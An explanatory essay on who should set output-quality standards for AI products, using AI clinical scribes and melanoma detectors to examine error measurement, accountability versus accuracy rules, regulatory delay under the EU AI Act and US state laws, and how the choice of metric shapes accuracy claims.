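# Who Sets Safety Standards for AI Products: Outside Regulators or the Organisations That Deploy Them

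## What it means to set a safety standard for an AI product

A safety standard for an AI product is a stated level of quality that the product's output must meet, with a way to measure it and a consequence for missing it. Legislators, regulators, courts, technical committees and the organisations that use AI can all help set one. People disagree about who should set these standards because hospitals, banks, law firms and public offices now use AI for work in which a mistake can hurt someone, often before any regulator has decided how good the output has to be.

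An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. In the summer of 2024, UC Davis Health, an academic medical centre in California, tested one with 31 volunteer physicians, who rated a sample of the drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that about one draft in twenty contained an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly recorded a patient as having diabetes, and another put the wrong dose of a medicine in the treatment plan.

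Taylor and colleagues judged the notes to be of generally high quality at a rate of one in twenty, and urged clinicians to keep checking them. Another hospital could switch the tool off at the same rate, and the rate alone can't settle which decision is right. Hospitals and family doctors in England use 27 different scribes. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a patient there was wrongly told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis, because a scribe had dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination".

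### The parts of an output standard

A standard for an AI scribe's output has to specify what counts as an error, which cases the test covers, how many errors are acceptable, who checks the output, and what happens when the tool fails to meet the standard.

Errors in a clinical note are hard to define because a note has no single correct version, and accuracy, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out, presupposes a standard of correctness. A transcript can be checked against what people said. Writing a note also takes judgment about what is relevant and what can safely be left out, according to *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare. The UC Davis physicians looked for four kinds of error: real remarks that the scribe misattributed or included by accident, omissions, inventions (known as hallucinations) and bias.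 They counted as an omission anything the physician would have included without the AI, so the result depends on the rater's habits. They also scored each error from 0 to 5 for potential harm, which separates serious errors that could change a decision about a patient from cosmetic ones.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how much the definition of a failure matters. They ran 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of other AI reviewers tried to refute each one. When the panel was told to reject any finding it could defensibly refute, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one failure. In a fifth of the notes, changing only this instruction from strict to lenient raised the share of suspected errors that survived review from 9.3% to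 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of these notes contained a failure, depending on the standard.

Neither end of that range is the true rate. A physician on the team reviewed blind nine suspected errors that the strict panel had rated important but rejected, and found that all nine were genuine failures. A hospital that writes "no more than 5% of notes may be wrong" into a contract has agreed to very little until it also specifies how a reviewer decides whether a note is wrong.

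The choice of test cases also affects the result. In the same audit, the failure rate was 43.4% on British primary-care consultations and 28.3% on American clinic visits. In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England tells hospitals and clinics to confirm that a scribe works for patients with different accents, and warns that speech impairments can make it less accurate. A test on routine check-ups in a quiet room would miss both problems. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their results may have been skewed because the UC Davis physicians were early adopters rating notes from their own clinics.

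A safety standard also needs an acceptance threshold, the measured performance below which an organisation may not use the tool. Zero errors is a poor threshold, since clinicians make mistakes in their notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of AI scribe notes and in 20% of the notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, considered it unclear in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do. The same product can pass a threshold of "no worse than the clinician" and fail a fixed ceiling on serious errors, or the reverse, and measurement can't settle which threshold to use. Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), a study of laws that treat AI harms as risks to manage, warned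 that such laws can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. This can easily happen with an error threshold, because setting one looks like an engineering task but means deciding how much harm to patients is tolerable in return for the time that clinicians save.

The checker can be the clinician who signs the note, a colleague with a recording, another AI system, the vendor or, by default, the patient. Healthwatch England heard from several patients who noticed errors that a professional had missed, including a healthcare worker who found a misdiagnosis in their own summary. A standard also needs to set out in advance what happens after an error is found. Correcting the note doesn't fix the tool, so the standard has to include action on the tool itself, for instance restricting it to simpler visits or suspending it until the vendor fixes the fault. Taylor and colleagues describe error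 types, a sample, a severity scale and reviewers, but no error rate at which the hospital would have stopped using the scribe.

Two organisations can do this work. The provider develops an AI system and places it on the market. The deployer, also called the operator, uses the system in its own work or offers its output to others. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, divides duties between the same two roles. UC Davis was the deployer, and the scribe's vendor was the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the companies behind the underlying models usually have more technical expertise, while deployers are better placed to understand the setting. Deployers also depend on providers for facts about the product. The UC Davis vendor could supply note-by-note figures on how heavily physicians had edited the drafts for only 960 of 7,545 notes. Fox and colleagues could not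 get a version number for any of the three scribes they audited. Without one, a hospital would struggle to know whether the product it tested in June is the one it is using in August.

### Accuracy rules and accountability rules

An accuracy rule limits how often, or in what way, the output may be wrong. A hypothetical rule for an AI scribe might require that, in a random monthly sample of drafts, no more than one in a hundred contain an error that could change treatment. An accountability rule sets out who must check, document or explain the output, or pay for harm it causes, without limiting the error rate.

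England has an accountability rule for AI scribes. On 29 July 2026, NHS England, which oversees the health service there, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, wrote jointly to hospital and regional executives. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, said boards should assure themselves that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving a scribe's output before it is used for patient care. Boards should also see to training, incident reporting and continuing oversight of risks. The letter contains no error rate. NHS England's longer guidance tells hospitals to define their own metrics for accuracy, reliability and uptime. It offers a sample figure for uptime, 99.9% availability, but none for accuracy.

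An accountability rule that requires clinicians to review an AI scribe's drafts can still improve accuracy, because careful review keeps errors out of the record. But the rule doesn't define when a tool is too poor for a hospital to use. A hospital could comply while using a scribe that makes a serious error in half its drafts, provided clinicians catch every one.

The MHRA has ruled that an AI scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises for a clinician's review. As BMJ Group reported in *AI scribes* (2026), doctors and patient advocates objected that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians was concerned that responsibility would rest on individual clinicians and hospital trusts, whereas a medical device framework would have shared it.

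### Three forms of rule

Rules also differ in the point at which they intervene in an organisation's work. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguished three forms. A rule can prescribe the equipment a firm must install or the steps it must follow. It can prescribe a result and leave the method to the firm, as when a regulator caps workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical. Or it can require the firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and keep records, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. For scribes, the first form might require a clinician to compare every draft with the transcript, the second might cap serious errors at one note in a hundred, and the third might require a hazard log and a monitoring plan.

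Their example of the management form is food safety. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at each stage of production and the points at which they could control them. For each point, the firm sets its own limit, decides how often to check it, and plans how to find the cause, bring the process back under control and keep the affected product off the market if a reading exceeds the limit. Government inspectors can review the plan and the records and take their own samples, and a firm that ships contaminated food is in violation even if it followed its plan.

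A firm can therefore be under a legal duty and still choose the number itself. This blurs the line between regulation and self-regulation, so it helps to reserve the term "self-set standard" for an output standard that an organisation writes and enforces for itself, without a legal duty to adopt that level. Such a standard may stand alone or operate under a management rule that an inspector enforces.

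Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of form depends on how easily government can measure the outcome and how much firms and their technology vary. If the outcome is easy to measure, government can prescribe results. If firms are much alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe a technique. The management form has the strongest case where outcomes are hard to measure and firms vary or keep changing, since firms know more about their own operations than the regulator does. AI scribes fit this last case fairly well, because there are dozens of products, vendors can update them without notice, and reviewers' estimates of how many notes are wrong differ by more than a factor of three. On this theory, NHS England's decision to ask hospitals for a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring framework was predictable.

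According to the theory, though, planning helps only if the regulator can make firms take the public goal seriously and carry out their plans. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for reducing that use, but does not require them to follow the plans.

### Before use and after harm

Any of these rules can apply before anyone uses a product. Device approval is the familiar example. In Britain, whether a scribe needs it depends on what the manufacturer intends and claims. According to the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), device law does not cover a scribe that summarises a consultation for the clinician to review, but it does cover an identical scribe, which may make the same mistakes, if the manufacturer advertises that the product "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

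Liability applies after an injury, when a court decides who, if anyone, must pay for it. The patient with the "null demyelination" result might have a claim over that note, and would not need to establish what share of the scribe's other notes were sound. Kaminski describes the drawbacks of relying on advance rules alone. Their drafters tend to assume that the technology will be used and try to fix its faults. The rules cope badly with harms that are hard to quantify, and they usually do nothing to compensate the people who get hurt. They also lack the feedback that lawsuits provide when an unforeseen harm occurs. But Coglianese and Lazer note in passing that the threat of paying damages is sometimes too weak to make firms behave as society would want. The threat is also vague for AI in the health service, where NHS England describes liability as largely uncharted, with little case law to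 go on.

### The argument for self-set standards

One response to all this is that deployers should stop waiting. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. Organisations put AI products to work before rules for them arrive.
2. When the rules do arrive, they fix who is accountable for errors and leave open how accurate the output must be.
3. So deployers must set and enforce their own output standards.

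The first two steps are factual claims, and either could be true of scribes but not of some other product. The third does not follow from the first two alone. If the law leaves the error rate open, somebody has to set it, but that could be the provider, a professional body, or a legislature that decides to write a different kind of law. *Against AI Half Measures* (Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, 2025) makes a complaint close to step 2, that American debate treats AI accountability as a matter of audits, assessments, certifications and similar procedures. But it draws nearly the opposite conclusion and argues that lawmakers should set substantive limits themselves. It calls ethical codes and advisory boards with no power to change a product "guardrail theater".

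The word "must" in step 3 also has two possible meanings. It can mean that deployers have no choice, because they are already using the tool and nobody else has set a level. One can test this claim by searching statutes, technical standards, product approvals and court decisions for a binding limit on errors. A single limit that covers a product refutes the claim for that product.

It can also mean that standards of this kind are enough to keep people safe. A gap in the law doesn't show this, and the evidence would have to come from what happens once an organisation's own standard becomes expensive: whether it runs the tests it promised, whether it ever withdraws a tool that saves it money, and whether fewer serious errors reach people as a result. Coglianese and Lazer accept that firms have their own reasons to be careful, since a food company known for making its customers ill will soon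 go out of business, but they assume that private incentives and public goals only partly overlap. The overlap may be smaller for AI scribes than for food, because a patient may not find out for years that a note is wrong.

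## Why rules arrive after AI products are in use

The argument for self-set standards starts from the claim that organisations begin using AI products before rules for them arrive. This is true of most of the rules that legislators have written specifically for AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, called this gap the pacing problem in a 2011 book chapter and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers write statutes for the technology that exists at the time, and the statutes stay the same as the technology changes. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower to act. Marchant has since recommended filling the gap with "soft law", meaning codes and standards without legal force, which is close to the view that deployers should set their own standards.

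The cause of the delay partly determines how far it justifies letting organisations set their own standards. A legislature can't write a good rule for a product while nobody knows how it fails, but it can shorten a delay caused by a late committee or a majority that would rather wait.

### What causes the delay

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, society could change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem with cars was dust from untarred roads.

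Machine learning makes the first half of Collingridge's dilemma worse. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the procedure that turns an input into an output. As Herbosch points out in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, a law review article on AI regulation, a machine-learning system derives its procedure from training data, so its developers often can't predict what it will produce or explain the result afterwards. To learn how often an AI scribe gets a diagnosis wrong, someone has to run it and count its errors. But some of this early ignorance is avoidable, because a vendor or regulator could count errors before launch, as Fox and colleagues did using consultations that involved no real patients.

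A hospital that uses an AI scribe could face the second half of the dilemma. After two years, managers may have shortened appointments on the assumption that doctors no longer need time to write notes, and newer doctors may never have worked without the tool. A rule that removed it would then be far more disruptive than it would have been at the start. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse. For a hospital, that might mean signing a short contract and having clinicians regularly write some of their own notes.

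Procedure takes time even when lawmakers know what they want. An EU regulation starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then negotiate a common text and vote on it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the EU AI Act and shows how long this process takes even when lawmakers hurry. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. According to the regulation's preamble, the EU's data protection bodies gave their opinion in January 2026, its Economic and Social Committee in March and its Committee of the Regions in May. Parliament settled its position on 16 June and the Council approved the law on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main deadline it postponed.

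Laws often require further guidance and technical standards after they pass. Under the Omnibus, the Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines for companies that build AI into regulated products, and until September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. Technical committees also have to write the detailed standards, which go through their own rounds of drafting and approval.

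Regulators also need staff and information. The European Union's lawmakers called on the Commission to give its AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, enough permanent staff with technical expertise, and acknowledged that national authorities had started late. If a hospital can't get a version number from the vendor of its AI scribe, an authority that has no contract with the vendor may know even less. The EU's database of AI systems is meant to help regulators get more information. Providers must register a system there if it has a sensitive use, even when they judge its risk too low for it to count as high-risk. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley.

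Finally, lawmakers may disagree, or decide to wait. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, although Congress had no comparable federal law to replace them. The Senate removed the provision that July by a vote of 99 to 1.

One reasonable argument for waiting is that an early rule may address the wrong problem. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are used to run chatbots. ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later, and legislators had to add the chapter during negotiations. The argument is weaker for a product like the AI scribe, because researchers have already catalogued its typical errors. Herbosch thinks both extremes, sweeping European-style regulation and a moratorium on new AI rules, fail by their own standards.

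### How late the EU AI Act is

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force that August, with its duties taking effect in stages. The most extensive duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit, or in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of the dates below come from Cooley's comparison of the Act before and after the Omnibus.

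| Duty or power | Date under the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
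| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The time between the Act's proposal and its duties becoming binding has grown from a little over five years to more than six and a half for hiring tools, and from just over six years to more than seven for AI medical devices. Passing the Act took only about three of those years. The rest is preparation time, which lawmakers have since extended.

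In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union's lawmakers explained that they extended the August 2026 deadline because standards, alternative guidance and national authorities were all late, and keeping the date would have raised compliance costs by more than they could justify. Providers may show they meet the law by following harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Without the extension, according to Cooley, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks.

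This is a decent reason for the delay, but it didn't make the delay necessary. Harmonised standards are optional, and the duties in the Act could have applied without them, though with more uncertainty and higher legal bills. Lawmakers weighed those drawbacks against the benefit of having the protections sooner and chose to wait. They had already made a different choice for general-purpose models. The duties for those models were added to the text years after the high-risk duties but took effect first, in August 2025, and providers can rely on a code of practice instead of a harmonised standard. The late national authorities are perhaps a better excuse, because a duty that nobody is ready to enforce may not protect many people.

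The Omnibus left much of the Act in place, including the bans on certain AI practices that have applied since February 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so the company behind a model may face supervision well before the hospital or employer that builds it into a high-risk tool. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, five months after the Council's vote, so EU lawmakers can evidently act quickly when the harm is obvious and most of them agree about it.

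For some products, the postponement amounts to an exemption. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system in a listed use that is already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if it is substantially modified after that date. The preamble to the Omnibus adds that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling others of the same type and model with no further obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A company that launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years under the old rules, while a competitor that launches an identical tool a month later has to comply at once. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

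The exemption is a small example of the entrenchment Collingridge described, because lawmakers decided that applying the rules to products already in use would be too disruptive. Its effect will depend on what counts as a substantial change. Vendors update AI products often, and a vendor that replaces the model inside a tool may lose the exemption. A vendor might also delay a useful update to keep the exemption.

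### Delay in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI, and some states have passed their own. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that the administration believes obstruct innovation. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. In the meantime, the prospect of such a case may make other states hesitate to pass similar laws.

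The AI law Colorado enacted in 2024 has had the most trouble, and its duties never took effect. PYMNTS, in *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), calls it a landmark law, meant to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, which broadly means AI output that leads to unfair decisions about people in protected groups. The law was due to apply from February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the new date, Colorado repealed it and replaced it with another law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026).

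Federal officials were slow to catch up with changes in state AI law. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal against such laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

The replacement may not start on time either. Colorado's attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on them on 26 October, about two months before the duties were due to begin in January. In that time the rules had to be finished and companies had to prepare. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the duties begin no sooner than twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general had kept the January date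 but told companies that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this statement doesn't bind the attorney general later. The objection is fair, but another twelve months would put the first duties more than three and a half years after the original law.

A lawsuit that the AI company xAI filed over the earlier law in April 2026 adds to the doubt, and enforcement is on hold (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). But in comments dated 26 October, Crenshaw still treats 1 January as the date companies must be ready, and a deployer in Colorado would be unwise to count on the lawsuit.

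By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills across both chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Much of the disagreement concerns pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law. A bipartisan House draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave alone state laws on their use or deployment (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would override state AI laws more broadly, but it would also let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

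By the end of September, Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and both senators ruled out committee action before the November elections.

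Democrats won majorities in both chambers in those elections, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. On 19 November Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two contenders, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that "the U.S. Senate is acting too slowly". He asked for a plan from day one, including support for outside evaluation of AI and clear rules to hold AI companies accountable, and suggested a select committee on AI. Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable, as Giella reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (2026).

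A federal law in 2027 is more likely than it looked in September, but far from certain. By Hickenlooper's count, Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature. The new plans are also aimed mainly at companies that develop AI. Independent evaluation of a leading developer's models might catch dangerous capabilities without establishing how many errors a clinic should accept in its notes.

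### The law that applies from the first day

Existing laws apply to AI products even before AI-specific rules arrive. A hospital that harms a patient by carelessly relying on an AI scribe can face a negligence claim, just as it could if a human typist had made the mistake. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about how accurate its AI product is, under a ban on deceptive practices that dates from the 1930s. Medical device law also applies to AI that meets the definition of a device. The EU has postponed the AI Act's additional requirements for medical devices to August 2028, but its 2017 regulation on medical devices remains in force, and a manufacturer must comply with it before selling a diagnostic tool.

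Herbosch argues that regulators should base new AI rules on established law and add a few cheap procedural safeguards, such as good documentation and clear accountability. Legislators who followed this advice would have less to write and might finish sooner.

The delay in AI-specific rules is also less inevitable than talk of a pacing problem suggests. Collingridge's dilemma may explain why nobody had rules for AI scribes in their first year, but not why Colorado twice postponed duties it had already enacted, or why the EU moved a deadline that had been in its own statute for two years. Legislators voted for those delays and could vote to reverse them. Anyone who argues that deployers must set their own standards because law is always late is treating political choices as unavoidable. That argument also carries a risk for the public, since legislators may feel less pressure to act if hospitals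 and banks appear to be handling the problem themselves.

Defenders of self-set standards reply, with good reason, that general law gives little guidance about any particular tool's output. In a negligence case, a court decides whether the hospital took reasonable care with one patient, usually years after the event. That test is little help to a manager who has to decide this month whether one serious error in twenty drafts is acceptable, especially while there are so few cases about AI. Consumer law mostly covers what sellers claim, so it gives customers little to enforce when a vendor advertises "high-quality notes" rather than a figure such as 99% accuracy. Medical device law can be more demanding, but in Britain it does not cover a scribe sold only as a summarising tool.

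Only the rules written for a particular kind of AI product usually arrive after the product is in use. General duties of care and honesty apply from the start, and although they don't specify an acceptable level of error, they give a deployer a reason to choose one early and test against it. If a patient sues over a note written in 2026, the hospital will have to explain what precautions it took that year, and a deadline in December 2027 will be a poor excuse for having taken none.

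## How EU law requires accuracy without naming a figure

The EU AI Act goes further than general duties of care by making accuracy a separate legal requirement. Under Article 15, providers must design high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act gives no figure and doesn't define "appropriate". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues reported in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) that no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision had yet clarified the phrase.

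The Act sets a direct accuracy requirement only for high-risk systems. The requirement doesn't cover an AI scribe that has no use listed as high-risk and doesn't need an outside assessment as a medical device, however many of its notes are wrong. It probably does cover a program that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, since EU device law is likely to require an outside body to assess the program before sale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use a melanoma detector as their running example.

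### From the provider's tests to the deployer's clinic

In machine learning, accuracy means the share of all predictions that are correct. When the Commission asked for technical standards under the Act, it used the word more broadly, to mean a system's ability to do the task its developers designed it for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. A provider therefore can't comply simply by reporting a high percentage of correct answers.

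The provider starts with the system's intended purpose, because every later step depends on it. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance and that suit this purpose. The law therefore requires the provider to have a number but lets it choose which one. In the technical documentation, the provider must list its metrics, justify them for this system, and state both the overall accuracy it expects and the accuracy for relevant groups of people. It must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in its instructions to deployers.

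In most cases the provider then assesses its own compliance. A company that sells a CV-screening tool can check its documentation and declare that the tool conforms, and nobody outside the company has to see the threshold before the tool goes on sale. Some systems, including many medical devices, need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to check products. After a sale, national market surveillance authorities can ask for the documentation and fine a provider that breaks the high-risk rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

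Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions and monitor how it performs. If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The Act doesn't specify how large a drop in accuracy should trigger this. Suppose a provider declares that its detector finds 90% of melanomas, and a clinic discovers that it found only 12 of the last 20. The clinic can compare its results with the declared figure and has a strong reason to act, but it has to decide for itself whether the gap is large enough to suspend use.

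As under the food-safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer described, the company sets its own limit but remains responsible for the result. A provider with perfect paperwork still breaks Article 15 if its system isn't accurate enough for its purpose. Article 15 is therefore an accuracy rule, although a vague one, and the claim that AI law only settles who is accountable is too strong. The claim does hold for the accuracy figure itself, which the Act lets the provider choose first, whereas the argument for self-set standards gives that choice to the deployer.

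### What harmonised standards should add

The vagueness of Article 15 is deliberate. EU product laws usually state the result that a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, are responsible for the AI standards and set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write them. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join the committee through their national bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft the text.

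Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the European Commission reviews it and, if it reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which the Commission's formal request limits to the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's published answers on AI standards, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, which have to show that the product does not comply. Providers that prove compliance another way carry the burden themselves.

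The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission first requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the Commission's extension to August 2025. The request covers ten areas, including accuracy, record keeping and cybersecurity.

Only the standard on quality management, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The standard sets out how a provider in any sector should define, run and maintain a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to control its own work. Companies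 that already followed ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, can't rely on it alone, because the Commission considers its aims and definitions different from the Act's.

Good procedures probably make good products more likely, but a provider with sound procedures for testing a melanoma detector can still choose a threshold at which it misses a third of cancers. A hospital that sees EN 18286 cited in a sales brochure learns something about the vendor's organisation, but not how often the product is wrong.

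### Which standard will cover accuracy

Readers looking for the European accuracy standard can easily find the wrong document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues and a guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, both give its number as prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). That was correct in 2025, when DIN, the German standards body, listed Part 2 of the prEN 18229 series as covering accuracy and robustness (a system's ability to keep working under changed or difficult conditions).

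The committee has since rearranged the series. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, gives Part 2 as transparency and has no part on accuracy. A newer entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists accuracy as Part 4, with a start date of 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from a project that supports European standards experts, also lists it as Part 4. DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract below it is about transparency. The current number for accuracy is prEN 18229-4, so a contract that cites prEN 18229-2 would commit the vendor to a standard on transparency.

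| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Sent out for enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | German public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| 5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

No draft on accuracy has reached enquiry, the stage at which national bodies and other interested parties comment, and the rest of the series gives little reason to expect one soon. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the logging draft was due to go out for enquiry in February 2025 but went out more than fifteen months later. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft on accuracy would have to reach enquiry around the end of 2026 for providers to have a cited standard when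 the duties for listed uses begin to apply in December 2027.

CEN and CENELEC have already shortened the process once. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that AI drafts with a positive enquiry result could skip the final vote, and that the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote saves months, but if someone spots a serious weakness during the enquiry, providers may still use the flawed text until a second edition appears.

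Even a finished accuracy standard is unlikely to contain an error rate. It is meant to cover terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for systems in any sector, which leaves little room for sector-specific figures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. They point out that European standards committees usually avoid hard value judgements and that scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across fields. A separate draft, prEN 18281, covers evaluation methods for computer vision and could help the maker of a melanoma detector run better tests, but they expect task-specific documents not to specify which errors are tolerable. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not tell whether anyone is developing them.

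### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Until someone else decides what "appropriate" means, the provider has to. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide that work into four choices: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, what data to test on, and where to set the threshold. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each one looks technical but also settles whose errors count and how much. Machine-learning researchers mostly use evaluations to rank models against one another, so a provider that does the same may show that its model outperforms a rival without checking whether it is good enough for patients.

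The choice of metric can make a useless tool look excellent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin cancer app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. Suppose 10,000 people use a detector and 20 of them have melanoma. A program that labels every mole "healthy" would miss all 20 cases but still be 99.8% accurate, because it is right about the other 9,980 people.

Two invented tools do look at the photographs. The broad tool flags a mole on slight suspicion and finds 18 of the 20 melanomas, with 300 false alarms. The narrow tool flags only very suspicious moles and finds 12, with 30 false alarms. Recall is the share of melanomas that a tool finds, and precision is the share of flagged people who have melanoma. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sick people correctly flagged and the share of healthy people correctly cleared. The F1 score combines recall and precision into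 one number between 0 and 1.

| Tool | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "healthy" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | None flagged | 50.0% | 0 |
| Broad | 18 of 20 | 300 | 97.0% | 90% | 5.7% | 93.5% | 0.11 |
| Narrow | 12 of 20 | 30 | 99.6% | 60% | 28.6% | 79.8% | 0.39 |

The tool that calls everyone healthy scores highest on plain accuracy, the broad tool on balanced accuracy, and the narrow tool on F1. The provider of any of them could therefore pick a respectable published metric on which its product comes first. The Act requires a justification for the metric, which should be enough to rule out the tool that calls everyone healthy, but this requirement is much less help in choosing between the other two.

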